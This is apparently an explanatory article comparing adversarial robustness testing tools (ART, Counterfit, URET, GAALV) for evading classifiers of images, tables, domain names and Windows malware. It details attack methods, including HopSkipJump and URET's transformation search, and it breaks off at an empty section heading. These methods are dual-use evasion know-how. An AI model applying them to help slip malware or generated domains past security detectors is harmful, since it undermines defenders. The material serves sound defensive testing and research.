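# General-purpose adversarial testing tools compared with attacks tailored to one kind of input

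## Evasion attacks and why the type of input matters

Adversarial testing is the search for small changes to an input that make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. A bank may test whether a minor edit to a loan application turns a rejection into an approval. A security company may test whether its detector still flags a malicious program after someone renames one section of the file. Testers can use a general framework, which is meant for many types of input, or a tailored attack, whose permitted changes or search method fit only one type. The choice is difficult largely because the best-known methods come from research on images and work poorly on most other types of input.

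The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning attacks, which interfere with a model during training, from evasion attacks, which change only the input to a trained model. The changed input is called an adversarial example there. Researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used a model's own gradients to compute the change, an approach that many later attacks refine.

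### The image case

Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, a paper on IBM's general framework of that name, write an evasion attack as a search for a function T. Let F be the model, x the original input, and T a function that applies a small change. An untargeted attack succeeds when the prediction changes at all:

F(T(x)) ≠ F(x)

A targeted attack succeeds only when the prediction becomes a class c that the attacker picked beforehand:

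F(T(x)) = c

For a model with just two classes, such as "malicious" and "harmless", these conditions amount to the same thing.

With an image, T is simple. The input x is an array of pixel values, and the attacker adds a second array d of the same size:

T(x) = x + d, with ‖d‖ < ε

The norm ‖d‖ is a single number for the size of the change, and ε is its upper limit. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed.

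To choose d, the attacker usually starts from the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the right answer. The gradient of the loss shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one.

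All of this works because pixels are numbers on a common scale, any pixel can change without forcing a change in another, and almost any array of pixel values in the permitted range is still an image. The norm limits the search and also keeps the picture recognisable to a person.

### What the attacker can observe

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. Few outsiders have this access. Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming it on the grounds that this tests a system against the worst-case adversary.

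With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and each submission is one query. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and measuring how far the score moves each time. If the model returns only a label, most small changes reveal very little because the label stays the same. Label-only methods therefore work along the boundary where the label changes. The Boundary Attack takes a random walk along it, and its successor, HopSkipJump, uses a better gradient estimate to reduce the number of queries. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

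NIST calls intermediate cases grey-box. An attacker might know which features a system computes but not the model that uses them. This assumption matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate step often turns raw data into numbers. Adversarial examples also often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and submit the result to the real target.

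*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) points out that organisations testing their own models have full access and can query them as often as they like, whereas a real attacker may need to limit queries to avoid detection.

### From input object to prediction

Outside image recognition, AI systems often use a program called a feature extractor to convert the input object, such as a file, a domain name or a loan application, into a list of numbers called the feature vector. The model makes its prediction from those numbers alone.

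One type of input is the domain name. Malicious software on an infected computer needs to find the server that issues its commands, and a fixed address would be easy to block. Many malware authors therefore use a domain generation algorithm, which produces many pseudo-random names, and the operator registers a few of them. Defenders train classifiers to tell generated names from ordinary ones. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues tested computes 20 numbers from each name, including its length, its number of dashes and the relative number of consonants and vowels, and passes them to a two-layer neural network. *DeepDGA* (2016) describes a similar design that passes features such as the entropy of the characters (a measure of how varied they are) to a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees.

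Without its ending, the domain name lfjx.com has four characters, no dashes, no vowels and, since all four letters differ, an entropy of 2 bits. Replacing the x with a z changes none of these values. Replacing the f with an a leaves the entropy the same but raises the share of vowels from zero to a quarter. There is no result between these two, because one letter can't be partly changed into another.

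Turning an executable file into a vector of numbers takes more steps. Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, which consists of headers, sections of code and data, and lists of functions the program imports. *EMBER* (2018), by Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, set out a standard way of converting these files, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes it as a widely used benchmark and feature definition. The latest version, in *EMBER2024* by Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), has 2,568 entries in its vector. They cover header fields, section sizes, how often each byte value occurs, 76 strings or string patterns that may hint at the file's behaviour, details of the digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that arise when software parses the file.

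Some of these properties vary in length: one file may import ten functions and another a thousand. The extractor therefore hashes the entries, using a formula to assign each one to one of a fixed number of bins. Different entries can land in the same bin, and nobody can recover the original list from the result. The vector then goes to LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. Joyce and colleagues report that their model catches 94.48% of malicious files when set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

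### Three obstacles outside images

**Feature extraction without gradients.** A gradient can show that a higher vowel share would make a generated name look more ordinary to the model, but not which letter to replace, because the calculation stops at the feature extractor. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that the mapping from objects to features is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker usually can't compute a file from a desired feature vector or use gradients to work out what to change in the file. Attackers can sometimes replace the extractor with a smooth approximation, but according to Eykholt and colleagues, this only works if the approximation behaves much like the original. That is hard to achieve for an extractor that parses a file and counts strings. Tree-based models like LightGBM have no useful gradient either.

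The problem persists in newer domain classifiers, which replace hand-made features by reading the characters directly. They convert each character into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that the model learns in training. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) ran gradient attacks on such embeddings, which produced vectors that had to be, in effect, rounded to real characters. The resulting name must still fool the classifier and must obey RFC 1035, the internet standard for domain name syntax.

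*Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (Sivaguru, Peck and colleagues, 2020) combines the domain name with information from the domain name system, which gives it features of different data types. One is the country where the server sits, coded as a number from 0 to 185. Another is a yes-or-no value for whether all the addresses belong to one subnet. A third is the number of seconds for which other machines may store the answer, which averages 109,447 for ordinary domains and 29,255 for generated ones. Adding 1 to the storage time makes no meaningful difference, but changing the subnet value by 1 reverses its meaning, and adding 1 to the country code moves the server to whichever country comes next in the coding.

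A single limit ε cannot sensibly bound these changes. Itzhakev and colleagues argue that the L2 and L∞ norms make sense only when every feature is numeric and on a common scale. They find L0 more useful for tables, since the number of altered columns gives some indication of the effort needed to alter them.

**Keeping the input valid and working.** A changed executable has to run, and a changed piece of malware has to go on doing its damage, or the attacker has gained nothing. Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), sort the rules that a changed object must obey into four kinds:

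- Available transformations: the changes that the attacker is able to make, such as adding data to a file without overwriting its instructions.
- Preserved semantics: the object must keep its meaning or function.
- Robustness to preprocessing: a routine cleaning step before classification must not undo the change.
- Plausibility: the result should not look obviously tampered with to someone who inspects it.

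Their paper also describes a complication called side-effect features. An attacker who adds one imported function to a program to change one entry of the vector also changes the file's size and byte counts, and some of those changes may push the prediction the wrong way.

Tabular data has its own constraints. Itzhakev and colleagues mention columns that an applicant cannot edit, such as date of birth, and columns that depend on others, such as body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. Other dependencies are looser. For example, a high income alongside weak financial indicators is possible, but may look odd enough to draw attention.

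The rules that apply depend on the use, and stricter rules are not always better. Image researchers keep changes small so that people will not notice them. Drichel and colleagues observe that people do not normally inspect the domain names that an undetected bot looks up, so the attacker has no reason to stay close to the original name. A test that allows only small changes could therefore give false reassurance.

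### A misclassified input that cannot exist

The talk slides for *URET* give the example of a financial record in which the total must equal savings plus spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model computes the score 2 × savings + spending − total and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The attacker may change each column by at most 5. Savings and spending raise the score and the total lowers it, so a gradient attack that ignores the rule adds 5 to both savings and spending and subtracts 5 from the total.

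| Record | Savings | Spending | Total | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 | Reject |
| After the attack on the feature vector | 45 | 65 | 95 | 60 | Approve |
| The same, with the total recomputed | 45 | 65 | 110 | 45 | Reject |

The attack counts as a success by the usual measure, but no applicant could produce the record that the model approved, because 45 plus 65 is 110 and the record gives a different total. Correcting the total makes the model reject the record again. A cleverer attack would not help, because when the total is correct, the score reduces to savings alone, and an applicant would have to raise savings by 10, twice the permitted amount.

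A feature vector is called realizable if some valid input object produces it. The vector in the middle row is not realizable. If such an attack searched every vector within the limit and found no misclassification, no valid record within that limit could fool the model either. A misclassified vector shows a weakness in the model's arithmetic but does not establish whether anyone could exploit it.

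### Measuring success and cost

The success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its limits. In the example above, it would be 100% for an attack on the feature vector and zero for one that respects the sum, against the same model and applicant. So testers also need the share of valid results, which is the proportion of reported successes that obey every constraint. A tester can check a sum or the syntax of a domain name automatically, but confirming that a modified program still works is harder and may require running it.

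The effort an attack takes can be measured in several ways. One is the number of transformations, meaning the permitted changes that turn the original input into the misclassified version, such as two replaced letters. Others are the number of queries to the model and the time the search takes per input.

Eykholt and colleagues average the number of transformations over successful attacks only, which can make a stronger attack look wasteful. If one method fools the model on ten easy inputs with one change each, and another does the same but also succeeds on ten harder inputs with three changes each, their averages are 1 and 2, even though the second method did everything the first one did. Their time per input also leaves out the training that some search methods need beforehand. This omission matters little over thousands of inputs but a good deal over fifty.

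Developers can use successful attacks in adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples while a model is learning and adds them, with their correct labels, to its training data. Vassilev and colleagues count it among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unmodified inputs.

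## How one tool is made to accept many inputs

A general framework has to give pictures, loan applications and domain names some common form before one attack can work on all of them. Developers have tried four designs, which differ most in how much work they leave to the tester. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) treats every input as an array of numbers. Microsoft's Counterfit runs attacks from other libraries and matches them to models by data type. IBM's URET searches through a list of permitted changes. GAALV, from researchers at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, trains a neural network for each kind of input to produce the changes.

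### A common numeric interface

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes ART, a Python library with wrappers, code that gives models from different machine learning libraries the same set of commands. The tester puts a PyTorch network or a LightGBM model into the matching wrapper and specifies the input's shape and the minimum and maximum values it can contain. Every attack can then call the same prediction function, which takes an array of inputs and returns a row of class scores for each. Wrappers for models with gradients also return the gradients, which white-box attacks use. If no wrapper fits, the tester can write a Python function that returns predictions and wrap that instead.

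A common interface lets a developer write an attack once and run it on models from many libraries, but it does much less to adapt the attack to the data. Nicolae and colleagues assume for most of their paper that the input is an image, with a width, a height and colour channels. The basic interface has one rule for keeping a changed input valid, called clipping, which resets any number outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. It has no setting for a rule such as "the total must equal savings plus spending".

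### HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels

Many of the attacks in ART need gradients, so they cannot run on tree-based models. HopSkipJump can, because it needs only the predicted label. It starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, however different from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*).

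To find a starting point, the attack mixes the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from a real example of the target class instead. Let x* be the original input, and let φ(x) be +1 if the model misclassifies x and −1 if it does not. Each query reveals one value of φ. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Binary search. The attack tests the point halfway between the misclassified input and x*, keeps the half in which the label changes, and halves again until the gap is tiny. The result is a point x just on the wrong side of the boundary.
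2. Estimating a direction. The attack takes B random directions u₁ to u_B, moves a small distance δ from x along each, and queries the model at every new point. It then computes

   g = (1 / (B − 1)) × Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − m) u_b

   where m is the average of the B values of φ. Directions that keep the label wrong pull g towards them and the others push it away. Subtracting m reduces the error when most of the points fall on one side of the boundary.
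3. Taking a step. The attack moves from x in the direction of g. The first step it tries is the distance from x to x*, divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. If the label there is correct, it halves the step until the label is wrong again.

The third step moves further into the misclassified region so that the next binary search can end closer to the original. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model approves an application when two columns add up to at least 1, and the original, at (0.2, 0.4), is rejected. The attack starts from an approved record at (1, 0.4), and binary search leads to (0.6, 0.4), at a distance of 0.4 from the original. For simplicity, the attack tries only four directions from there. Raising either column keeps the approval and lowering either one loses it, so g points diagonally upwards. A step of 0.4 in that direction leads to about (0.88, 0.68), and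 binary search back towards the original ends at about (0.48, 0.52). The distance is now 0.31 and the smallest possible is 0.28, so one round has achieved most of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues use 100 random directions in the first round and increase the number in proportion to √t, where t is the round number, so the fourth round uses 200. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 3,072 numbers each, their settings imply 18 queries for a binary search, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. With that many queries, their attack reduced the median L2 distance to 0.56 for one network, while the Boundary Attack reduced it only to 2.78.

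Larger inputs and targeted attacks need more queries. On ImageNet pictures, which have about 150,000 numbers each, the median distance for untargeted attacks was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. For targeted attacks, it was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues note that a defender could interfere with any label-only attack by limiting queries near the boundary or by adding an "unknown" class for doubtful inputs.

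The researchers also tried HopSkipJump on a defence that classifies many random points around the input and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box adaptive attack designed for such defences. The random votes blurred the boundary, so they had to loosen the binary search to keep the attack stable.

HopSkipJump runs on any array of numbers because none of its three steps refers to pixels. Chen and colleagues even test it on a random forest, which has no gradient. But the binary search assumes that the midpoint between two inputs is also a valid input. In the domain classifier by Sivaguru and colleagues, the midpoint between the countries numbered 10 and 20 is country 15, which may be unrelated to either, and the midpoint between yes and no is 0.5. A tester can round such values afterwards, but the attack stops just past the boundary, so even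 slight rounding may restore the correct label. The attack also uses one step length for every column, which is hard to choose when one column holds storage times in seconds and another holds a yes-or-no value.

### An automation layer over other libraries

Microsoft's *Counterfit* takes most of its attacks from other libraries. According to its README, it builds on ART, TextAttack (a library of attacks on text models) and AugLy (a Facebook library that applies ordinary distortions such as blurring, rotation and emoji overlays). The user describes the model as a "target", with a data type, an input shape, the possible outputs, some sample inputs, and functions that load the model and return its predictions.

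Microsoft's *Public internal CF updates to public*, the code change that introduced Counterfit 1.1.0, contains the procedure for matching attacks to targets. Each attack has tags such as "image" or "tabular". If the target's data type is not among them, Counterfit prints an error and does not build the attack. HopSkipJump has both tags, so a user can run it on the sample models for handwritten digits and credit fraud, but not on the one for film reviews.

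A "tabular" tag means only that an attack accepts a row of numbers. The README lists 13 attacks for tables, and all 13 also appear in its list for images. One is the spatial transformation attack, which shifts and rotates images. Some of the others, such as KnockOff Nets, copy a model rather than try to fool it. Counterfit makes ART's attacks easier to run on tables without making them better suited to tabular data.

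In a sample session from the same code change, a user ran HopSkipJump on a model for satellite images. The attack could not find a misclassified starting image, and the log recorded the failure. Counterfit then printed "success: Attack completed". It prints this message whenever a run finishes without an error, so counting the messages would give the wrong success rate.

### Search over changes that the user defines

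Eykholt and colleagues designed URET partly for inputs that cannot pass through a numeric interface. The user names the data types in the input and specifies how each may change, and URET searches for a sequence of those changes that makes the model give a wrong answer. It comes with transformations for several common data types and an interface for writing others. Users can define constraints and links between columns, which URET enforces while it generates each example. The transformations can act on the input object before feature extraction, so the attack needs no gradient through the extractor. Before URET can test a new type of input, someone has to write transformations that keep the input valid, and for an executable file, writing them may be most of the work.

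### A learned encoder and decoder for each domain

Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, avoid searching afresh for every input. They train a network that produces a change in a single pass. Their framework, GAALV, has four parts:

- an encoder, which turns the input into a short list of numbers with some randomness added
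- a decoder, which turns that list into a proposed change
- a combination function, which applies the change to the input
- a similarity function, which measures how far the result is from the original.

Training favours changes that cause misclassification and penalises large ones. The framework provides this training objective. The user supplies all four parts, along with training examples and white-box access to the model. Gradients must pass from the model back to the encoder, which rules out tree-based models and feature extractors that have no gradient. Bose and colleagues leave a black-box version to future work.

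For images, the parts are standard: convolutional networks, simple addition and the L2 norm. For text, the decoder shifts the embedding of each word, and the combination function replaces the result with the nearest real word. That replacement has no gradient, so Bose and colleagues developed a smooth substitute, a weighted average over the vocabulary, which raised the success rate on the training reviews from 9% to 71%. For graphs, the model under attack classifies points in a network by their own attributes and those of their neighbours. GAALV can change the attributes but not the links.

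The table gives success rates on the inputs used to train GAALV, next to the best comparison attack in each case.

| Task | GAALV | Best comparison attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 92% | 100% |
| IMDB film reviews, at most 15% of words changed | 71% | 36% |
| Cora graph, changing the point itself | 88% | 99% |
| Cora graph, changing only its neighbours | 62% | 33% |
| CiteSeer graph, changing the point itself | 81% | 99% |
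| CiteSeer graph, changing only its neighbours | 54% | 38% |

GAALV did worse on images, where gradient attacks are mature, and better on text and on the harder graph task. A simpler version without the randomness reached 97% on the images and 100% on both graphs when it could change the point itself. The text result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison figures come from another paper, and Bose and colleagues left out a stronger kind of attack, a genetic one, which its developers had run on only a small part of the data. They also report no test of whether the altered reviews keep their meaning. They acknowledge that a thorough comparison would need more benchmarks, especially for images.

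GAALV's clearest advantage is on new inputs. It fooled the model on 81% of new CIFAR-10 images and 61% of new reviews without further search. Because the encoder is random, a tester can also try again after a failure. Within 100 more attempts, GAALV succeeded on 71% of the test images that the model had still classified correctly.

### How the work divides

| Tool | The tool supplies | The tester supplies | Inputs it cannot handle |
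|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Wrappers, attacks on arrays, clipping | A model or prediction function, the input's shape and range | Inputs with rules linking their values, unless the library includes an attack made for them |
| Counterfit | Commands, matching by data type, access to other libraries | A target with its data type, samples and functions | Inputs for which those libraries have no suitable attack |
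| URET | Search methods, transformations for common types, enforcement of constraints | Constraints, settings, and transformations for other types | Inputs for which nobody has written transformations that keep them valid |
| GAALV | A training objective | Four parts per domain, training data, white-box access | Inputs to models or feature extractors without gradients |

A tool that requires less information about the input can do less to keep it valid. ART and Counterfit are quick to set up because they need little more than a prediction function and a description of the array. URET and GAALV can reflect much more of the input's structure, but only if the tester knows that structure and specifies it in a form the tool can use. A company with twenty models that take similar tables could write one set of URET transformations and reuse most of it, but if each model took an unrelated type of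 input, the company would have to repeat much of that work for each one.

### Testing the coverage claims

Published accounts of what Counterfit covers contradict one another. When Microsoft introduced the tool, it said that Counterfit "strives to be data agnostic" and works with text, images or generic input. In December 2021, Microsoft announced support for models that take tables, images, text, HTML or Windows executables. Counterfit's README mentions only text, tables and images. In a table comparing their own tool, URET, with others, Eykholt and colleagues mark Counterfit as supporting text but not tables or custom inputs. They were describing a competitor, but they give reasons that others can check.

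The disagreement about tables comes from different definitions of tabular data. Eykholt and colleagues mean data that mixes categories, yes-or-no values, whole numbers and decimals, often with rules that link the columns. They point out that neither ART nor TextAttack can enforce such rules. For Microsoft, a tabular target is a row of numbers, and the sample credit fraud model takes 30 of them. IBM Research also used the broader sense when it presented ART's first major release as an extension to tabular data. Counterfit's attacks on tables come from ART, so Counterfit can attack a model that takes a table but cannot ensure that an applicant could submit the altered row. The stricter definition is therefore the useful one for a bank testing a loan model.

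Sources disagree about whether Counterfit supports executables, and differing definitions do not explain why. Eykholt and colleagues argue that it cannot, because its attacks change feature vectors, and a tester can turn a changed vector back into a file only if the features are easy to interpret. Microsoft's announcement refers to models that accept executable files as input, yet the public README lists no target or attack for executables or HTML. According to the version 1.0 notes, Microsoft's internal version may have different targets and algorithms, which could explain the gap, though Microsoft does not say so. The claim that Counterfit cannot support executables is a little too strong, since users can add their own attacks. Someone could write one that edits executable files, but it would still be a tailored attack, even though it ran inside Counterfit.

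ART makes the broadest claim. Its package page, PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*, lists support for "all data types", with images, tables, audio and video as examples. The latest version, 1.20.1, came out on 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228*, a 2026 security advisory that covers all versions up to that one, describes a flaw in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. The flaw lets an attacker run code of their choice on the machine doing the evaluation.

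NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that version 1.20.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox dropped support for the machine learning libraries MXNet and TensorFlow 1. It also added newer models from the YOLO family, which locate objects in pictures. The toolbox's documentation still lists both libraries, so its list of attacks may be out of date as well.

Much of ART's breadth comes from collecting attacks tailored to different types of input under one interface. Besides attacks on arrays in general, ART includes LowProFool for tables, Malware Gradient Descent for malicious programs, two attacks on speech recognition and others for video. It has no evasion attack made for text, and Counterfit relies on TextAttack for that. A tester who uses ART on malware or speech saves the effort of connecting the attack to the model, but still depends on someone having built an attack for that type of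 input.

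## Searching through permitted changes, step by step

URET builds every attack from changes the tester has declared acceptable. It applies some of these changes to the original input, keeps the most promising results, and changes those again. The search stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out.

### Inputs as vertices, changes as edges

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. In URET, each vertex is one version of the input, and each edge is a transformation that turns one version into another. For example, replacing the x in the domain name lfjx.com with a z is an edge from the vertex lfjx.com to the vertex lfjz.com. An evasion attack is a path from the original input to any vertex that the model misclassifies, and a short path means few changes.

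Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues used this idea before URET, in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (2018). They called the structure a transformation graph and gave every edge a cost, such as the money an attacker would spend on the change. They looked for the lowest-cost misclassified input, mainly with A* search, which is guaranteed to find it under certain conditions. Their framework covers only two-class models. URET also works on models with more classes, but its standard scoring functions ignore what each change would cost an attacker, so a tester who cares about cost has to write one that includes it.

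Building the whole graph in advance is usually impossible. Eykholt and colleagues' formula for domain names of 3 to 63 characters gives about 6 × 10⁹⁸ vertices. URET therefore creates vertices only as the search reaches them.

Some graphs are much smaller. Eykholt and colleagues also tested models that approve or reject US mortgage applications using 13 columns of data. They let URET change seven of these columns, all categorical.

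| Column | Possible values | Alternatives to the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7 | 6 |
| Score type | 8 | 7 |
| Underwriter | 6 | 5 |
| Loan limit | 2 | 1 |
| Loan duration | 2 | 1 |
| Gender | 2 | 1 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

One edge changes one column to another of its values. If every other value is allowed, 22 edges lead away from each application.

### Two ways to score an input

To choose among the edges, URET needs a measure of how close each new input is to fooling the model. The first scoring function is the classifier loss:

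score = L(F(z), y)

Here z is the current input, F(z) is the model's output for it, y is the model's prediction for the original input, and L is the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to y for the current input. If the model rejects an application with a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. A change that lowers this probability to 60% raises the loss to 0.51, so it counts as progress even though the model still rejects the application. With two classes, the decision flips when the loss passes 0.69. For a targeted attack, URET lowers the loss for the target class instead.

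This score needs probabilities, because with labels alone every application that the model still rejects gets the same score. Decision trees cause a milder version of the problem. A tree gives the same probability to all applications in the same leaf, so many changes don't change the score.

The second function scores an input by its distance from a target feature vector:

score = −D(E(z), f)

E is the feature extractor, D is a measure of distance, and f is a misclassified feature vector that the tester has already produced with an existing attack, such as projected gradient descent. The minus sign gives higher scores to inputs whose features are closer to f, so URET searches for a real object whose features are close to that target. The tester can also produce f with HopSkipJump, which needs only labels. This score can therefore be used when the model's probabilities are unavailable, though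 HopSkipJump must query the model first.

The search may never reach f. If the target is a four-letter name with 30% vowels, the nearest possible shares are 25% and 50%. URET therefore also stops when it finds an input that the model misclassifies, however far that input is from f. An input may also come very close to f and still get the right label.

The choice of D matters a great deal. URET's PyPI page, *Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (for Evasion)*, gives cosine distance as the default, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Eykholt and colleagues used it in their test on domain names to compare the change in features that a transformation caused with the change that projected gradient descent had computed. A change in the right direction gets a perfect score even if it is far too small. For executable files, they used L2 distance, which takes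 size into account but lets features with large values dominate unless the tester rescales them.

The published descriptions differ on the sign of the score. In the paper, a higher score is better, but according to the PyPI page, URET minimises the score. For the distance score, this only means dropping the minus sign. For the classifier loss, the same page uses the plain loss for untargeted attacks and the negative loss for targeted ones. Minimising either would move the search away from misclassification. Anyone adding a scoring function should first check its direction on a case where the right move is obvious.

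### Ranking the changes without looking far ahead

URET has four ways of ranking the edges leaving a vertex. Random ranking picks edges without scoring them, making queries, or considering the input, so it is fast and mainly useful as a baseline or as part of simulated annealing, described below.

Brute-force ranking applies every available transformation and scores each result. With the classifier loss, that takes one model query per transformation, or 22 for a mortgage application. With the distance score, it runs the feature extractor on every result, and URET queries the model only to check for a misclassification. Brute force gives the most accurate ranking because it scores real inputs. But it evaluates only one step at a time, so it gives a low rank to a change that helps only in combination with another.

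The lookup table moves most of this work to a training phase. URET applies brute force to a small set of training inputs and records the average score for each transformation. During the attack, it ranks the available transformations by these averages, without applying them or querying the model. It still queries the model to check the inputs that the search selects. Eykholt and colleagues trained their mortgage table on 500 applications. At 22 changes each, that would take 11,000 queries, but the same table can then be used for every application under attack.

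The table ranks changes the same way for every input. Suppose changing the loan duration led to a score of 0.9 for one training application and 0.1 for another, while changing the score type led to 0.4 for both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so URET will always rank the duration first, even for applications like the second one.

The table's averages can also mislead because they record the scores that transformations led to, not the improvements they made. A transformation available mostly for borderline applications can therefore rank highly without having done much. Training on approved and rejected applications together also makes the averages less informative. A change that makes approval more likely raises the loss for a rejected application and lowers it for an approved one, so the two effects partly cancel. A tester who wants to attack in both directions would do better to train a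 separate table for each.

### Training a model to rank changes

Model-guided ranking also avoids trying every change, but it does take the current input into account. Eykholt and colleagues trained their ranking model with deep Q-learning, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used to teach a neural network to play video games (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013).

In a game, a move may be worth making only because of what it allows later. The network therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then making the best possible choices. Suppose that the action brings an immediate reward r and leads to a new state s′. Training then moves the estimate for Q(s, a) towards

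r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the network's current estimate for the best next action a′, multiplied by a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the game ends at s′, the target is r alone.

Mnih and colleagues gave their network one output for each action, so a single pass ranks every action. They also stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive moves are too alike to learn from efficiently. To get the network to try new actions, they had it choose entirely at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to 10%.

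In URET, the state is the current input, an action is a transformation, and the reward is the score of the resulting input. Suppose change A raises the score only to 0.3 but allows a second change that raises it to 1.2. Change B raises it to 0.5, but no second change gets it above 0.6. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.38 and B is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.04. Brute force would rank B first, but only the path through A passes the 0.69 needed to flip the decision.

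The games that Mnih and colleagues used had between 4 and 18 possible actions. The name lfjx has far more. Each of its four characters can become any of 35 other letters or digits, any of 36 can go into five places, and the attacker can delete any of the four, which makes 324 changes. An untrained network that explored these at random would seldom find a useful sequence. Eykholt and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure:

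1. Before working on a training input, they apply a random series of transformations to it. They call this series the "ideal sequence", and the input at the end of it is the goal.
2. At each step of training, the next action comes from the ideal sequence, from the network being trained, or from a random choice among the available transformations.
3. When the sequence ends, they judge the chosen actions by both the search objective, such as the classifier loss, and the ideal sequence, and update the network.

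As training goes on, more of the actions come from the network. By then, it has been trained on many valid multi-step paths that it might never have found alone.

The "ideal" sequence is a random series, so the name overstates how good it is. Eykholt and colleagues do not say that the goal has to fool the model, and they give no formula for combining the two criteria in the third step. The name makes most sense with the distance score. If the goal's features serve as the target f, the sequence reaches it, because the goal was made by applying that sequence. With the classifier loss, following the sequence may not raise the score.

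Outsiders may also find this ranking hard to reproduce. In an appendix, Eykholt and colleagues say they left their model-guided ranking out of the public code because it is proprietary, although according to PyPI, URET includes an example based on reinforcement learning.

After training, the network can rank changes without querying the model under test, which is queried only to check selected inputs. But the rankings depend on the model the network was trained against. If a bank retrains its mortgage model, the network may still give high ranks to changes that exploited the old one. The lookup table has the same weakness but is much easier to rebuild.

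### Beam search and the mortgage count

The ranking says which edges look best, and the search decides how many of them to follow. Beam search follows a fixed number, called the beam width, for a fixed number of rounds, called the depth. The depth is therefore also the limit on the number of transformations. For mortgages, Eykholt and colleagues used a width of 5 and a depth of 2. With brute-force ranking, the search proceeds as follows:

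1. Apply each of the 22 possible changes to the original application and score the results.
2. If the model misclassifies one of them, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, keep the five with the highest scores, apply all 22 possible changes to each, and score those results.

If the second round also fails, URET returns the application with the best score, so the tester has to check the model's prediction for any output to know whether the attack succeeded. With a width of 1, the method always continues from the single best result, which Kulynych and colleagues list as hill climbing.

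The table compares the size of this search with the number of applications it could have tested.

| Quantity | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored by beam search, at most | 22 + 5 × 22 | 132 |
| Different applications within two changes | 22 + 185 | 207 |
| All combinations of the seven columns | 7 × 8 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 5,376 |

These totals are calculated from the column sizes in the paper by Eykholt and colleagues, which does not give the totals itself. They assume that every other value in a column is allowed. The 185 is the number of ways to change two columns. For example, age and score type can change together in 6 × 7 = 42 ways, and adding the counts for all 21 pairs of columns gives 185. The 5,376 includes the original application.

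The 132 candidates include repeats, because a second change can undo the first or replace it with another value in the same column, and two kept applications can lead to the same result. Under the same assumption, the search tests at most 113 different applications, so it misses at least 94 of the 185 two-column changes, those in which neither change was among the best five on its own. A failed beam search therefore does not show that an application is safe from two changes. Testing all 207 would show whether it is, with only 75 more queries.

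That option isn't available for domain names. About 48 million sequences of three single-character changes start from lfjx, though many produce the same name. For domain names, Eykholt and colleagues used beam search with a width and depth of 3, which scores at most 2,916 candidates.

Counting sequences of changes can make an exhaustive search look much harder than it is. Kulynych and colleagues describe a Twitter-bot detector that uses two numbers, the age of the account in days and the number of replies to its tweets. An attacker can raise or lower either number by one at each step. For up to 30 steps, they give an upper limit of 4³⁰ vertices in the graph, which would take 36 years to search at a billion per second. But the order of the steps doesn't affect the final account. Even if each number could move by 30 in either direction, there would be at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 different accounts,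 and a search that keeps track of visited accounts could test them all quickly.

### Simulated annealing

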